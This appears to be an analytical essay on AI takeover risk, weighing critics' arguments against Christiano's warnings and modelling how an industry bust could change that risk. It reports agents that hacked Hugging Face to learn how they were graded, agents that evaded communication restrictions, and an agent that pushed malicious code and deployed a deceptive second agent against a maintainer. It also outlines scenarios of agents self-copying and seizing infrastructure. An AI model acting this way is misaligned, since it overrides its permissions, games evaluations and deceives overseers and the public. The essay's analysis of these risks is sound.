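Some critics think AI will never have the ability to take over. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI, that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough, and that talk of models improving themselves is a way to avoid the technical details. If Newport is right, capability will plateau below the dangerous level. METR's findings mostly concern tasks with clear answers, so they don't refute his view, but they do provide some evidence for the self-improvement argument.

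Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a stronger objection because it still applies if AI keeps getting more capable. They distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change the world. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, and expect people and organisations to remain in control. In their view, the limits that slow AI's spread through the economy also limit its power.

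If an AI system designs a far better factory, somebody still has to buy the land, get the permits and wait for the concrete to set. If the design depends on facts nobody has measured, the system needs experiments, many of which can't run faster than the physical process they test. At each stage the system needs cooperation from people who can refuse. They usually give AI more authority only after it has done well with less, and they can take that authority away after a failure. A hospital that spends three years deciding whether AI may schedule operations won't inadvertently give it control of the whole building. A system trying to take over would also face defenders with AI of their own.

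Narayanan extends the argument to AI developers in a later note. If people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI. People then do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which keeps them involved at enough points to supervise the whole. The precedent is software, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet those companies still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. By this reasoning, even a company that had automated every research task might not have an intelligence explosion.

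Narayanan makes an important exception for "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which AI builds its own successors without people. This could break the balance between human and AI control, and Narayanan thinks regulators should target it directly. So the disagreement is partly about whether AI companies are close to achieving full RSI.

### Three replies

The obstacles to adopting AI are weakest inside the companies that develop it. Their staff know the product better than anyone, they have few old systems to replace, and usually no outside regulator has to approve internal use. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes Christiano's scenario, in which a swarm of a developer's internal agents gains effective control of the company and copies itself onto outside computers. Billions of superhumanly capable copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and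 overthrow the US government. This scenario doesn't require insurers or hospitals to adopt AI first.

The later steps are harder to believe, because governments have soldiers, buildings and the ability to cut off electricity. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have skills that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a system to fail at much that it had never practised. Nobody has a good test of how far skills learned in simulation would carry over to a conflict with governments.

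A second reply is that AI systems may take access instead of waiting for people to grant it, for example by deceiving someone who has it or breaking into a computer. A reader responding to the Effective Altruism Forum post *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* agreed that individual intelligence doesn't bring power by itself, but thought that groups with more collective intelligence generally get their way if they also have opportunities to use it in the physical world. Thousands of AI agents working together would be more like such a group than like one clever person. They would still need those opportunities, so much depends on their ability to obtain access.

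Competition could also lead people to give AI systems access willingly. If one company's AI agents can spend money without approval and its rival's have to wait for a manager, the first company will often act sooner. The rival may then drop the approval step, even if both companies would prefer to keep it. Armies could face the same choice with much more at stake. This pressure seems strong among AI developers but weak in most of the economy, where firms are adopting AI slowly. As long as adoption stays slow, it is a safeguard against this route to takeover.

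### What the incidents of 2026 showed

Several incidents in 2026 are directly relevant to whether AI systems will take access that nobody gave them. In the most prominent one, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) also describes agents that used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions.

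In another incident, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project to complete its assignment. When the project's human maintainer got in the way, the agent set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code, according to Christiano's account in Field. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, counted this among three incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models acted against real systems without specific authorisation (*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, 2026).

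These cases support the reply about access and also fit the worry about goals. The agents at OpenAI were trying to do well in an evaluation, and at least some of them treated other people's security as an obstacle, which they could do without secretly wanting power.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the same events support their own view. The agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small. Known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If AI systems fail in small ways before they are capable of large failures, people will have a chance to respond.

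But they also concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at computer security. These are large concessions because the original argument relied on organisations being cautious with AI, and those with the most capable systems turned out not to be cautious enough.

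The reassuring part of the record is also incomplete, because we know only about the incidents that somebody noticed. We would expect the agents behind those incidents to be bad at hiding even if others were good at it. METR's work inside the four companies reduces this worry, because METR assessed what agents could do instead of counting those that got caught. But its conclusion that rogue deployments wouldn't last dates from early 2026, before several generations of better models.

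On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is convincing, at least for the next few years, against a takeover that begins with customers handing AI too much control. It is much less convincing against a takeover that begins inside an AI developer. It still gives good reason to doubt that AI could quickly or easily complete the final steps, which would require defeating governments in the physical world.

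### Christiano's warning

Christiano opened the first of his three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells reports that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow development, but thought the risk would be exceptionally high even if they did.

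In an interview a few days later, Christiano said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that superintelligence had perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nothing slowed down. His main short-term worry is that companies are automating AI development (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control superintelligence, though he hopes AI systems will help find one that does.

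Christiano has led safety work at OpenAI and at a US government institute. He recently joined OpenAI's board, but he gave the interview as a private citizen. His numbers are still judgements about something that has never happened, and other experts give different ones. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

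These dates affect how much a bust could help. Cuts in spending take a year or two to reduce the supply of new computing power, so the crash of autumn 2026 would come too late to prevent a takeover in 2027. If Erdil's median is right, there is plenty of time for a bust to cause a delay and for the industry to recover.

Christiano argues that developers should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise a rival such as China could steal them, making it very hard for the developers to slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong. In a bust, companies might do nearly the opposite, because they would have less money for security and, with fewer chips, a strong reason to keep looking for better algorithms.

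### Why a delay may not make AI safer

Safety research needs money as well as time. Suppose a bust delays a dangerous system's arrival from three years away to five, and the company halves its safety team when the bust begins. Before the system arrives, the team will do two and a half years' worth of work at the old rate, instead of three. The delay increases the total only if the team keeps more than 60% of its capacity. However, work on models close to the dangerous level may be more useful than earlier work, and a bust could lengthen the period in which that work is possible, so a smaller team might still make more progress if it kept its access to the best models.

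A bust might also leave fewer companies in control of advanced AI, and so fewer places where something can go wrong. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of their systems, the chance that at least one did would be about 23%. With two developers, it would be about 10%. But if those two became less careful because they were short of money, and each one's chance rose to 12%, the total would again be about 23%.

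Outside supervision might also get harder. Participation in METR's study of the four companies was voluntary, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. If only two leading developers were left, one withdrawal would limit such a study to the other. Employees who objected to their company's safety decisions would also have fewer employers to move to.

#### When the money comes back

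Researchers would keep improving algorithms during a bust, so progress could be unusually fast afterwards. Suppose compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows twelvefold. Suppose also that during a three-year bust, compute doesn't grow and algorithmic efficiency only doubles each year.

Investors then return, and a developer expands its computing power sixteenfold in one year. If the computing power a dollar buys has grown 40% a year, the new chips cost about five and a half times what the developer paid for the old ones. With algorithms still doubling in efficiency each year, effective compute grows 32-fold that year, compared with twelvefold before the bust. The developer is still far behind where it would be without the bust, but its models are changing faster than ever.

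Developers would use better algorithms in smaller models during the bust, so testers would see the improvement and it wouldn't be much of a surprise. Surprises would more likely come from methods that work best at a large scale, which nobody could afford to try until funding recovered. Safety teams would then have to judge a much larger jump between one model and the next, perhaps with recently rehired staff.

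Investment can return quickly, as it did for self-driving companies after 2023. But data centres take a year or more to build, so there would usually be some warning. A sixteenfold expansion in one year would be possible only if many sites were already half-finished or empty, and a slower recovery would not cause a jump.

#### Weighing a delay

The total risk of losing control of AI by some date is the chance that AI reaches a dangerous level by then, multiplied by the chance that people lose control if it does. Suppose these chances are 50% and 20% without a bust, for a total of 10%. Suppose also that a bust would cut the first to 35% but raise the second to 30%, because of weaker safety work and a hurried recovery. The total would then be 10.5%, slightly higher than without the bust, even though AI is less likely to reach a dangerous level by that date.

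These figures are only illustrative, and small changes to them reverse the result:

| Case | Chance of reaching the dangerous level by the date | Chance of losing control if AI reaches it | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bust | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Bust, with safety work badly cut | 35% | 30% | 10.5% |
| Bust, with smaller cuts | 35% | 25% | 8.75% |
| Bust, with safety work protected | 35% | 20% | 7% |
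| Bust, with the extra time used well | 35% | 15% | 5.25% |
| Short bust, with safety work badly cut | 45% | 30% | 13.5% |
| Long bust, with safety work badly cut | 20% | 30% | 6% |

If the chance of reaching the dangerous level is 35%, the bust lowers total risk as long as the chance of losing control stays below about 28.6%. A short bust is the worst case in the table because companies cut safety work but gain little time. A long bust lowers the risk even with severe safety cuts, at least up to the chosen date.

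The choice of date matters because a delay pushes some of the danger past that date. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of reaching the dangerous level eventually, with or without a bust. If the chance of losing control at that point stays at 20%, the eventual risk is 18% either way. If safety work never recovers from the cuts and that chance is 30%, the eventual risk rises to 27%. If researchers use the extra time to lower the chance to 15%, the eventual risk falls to 13.5%.
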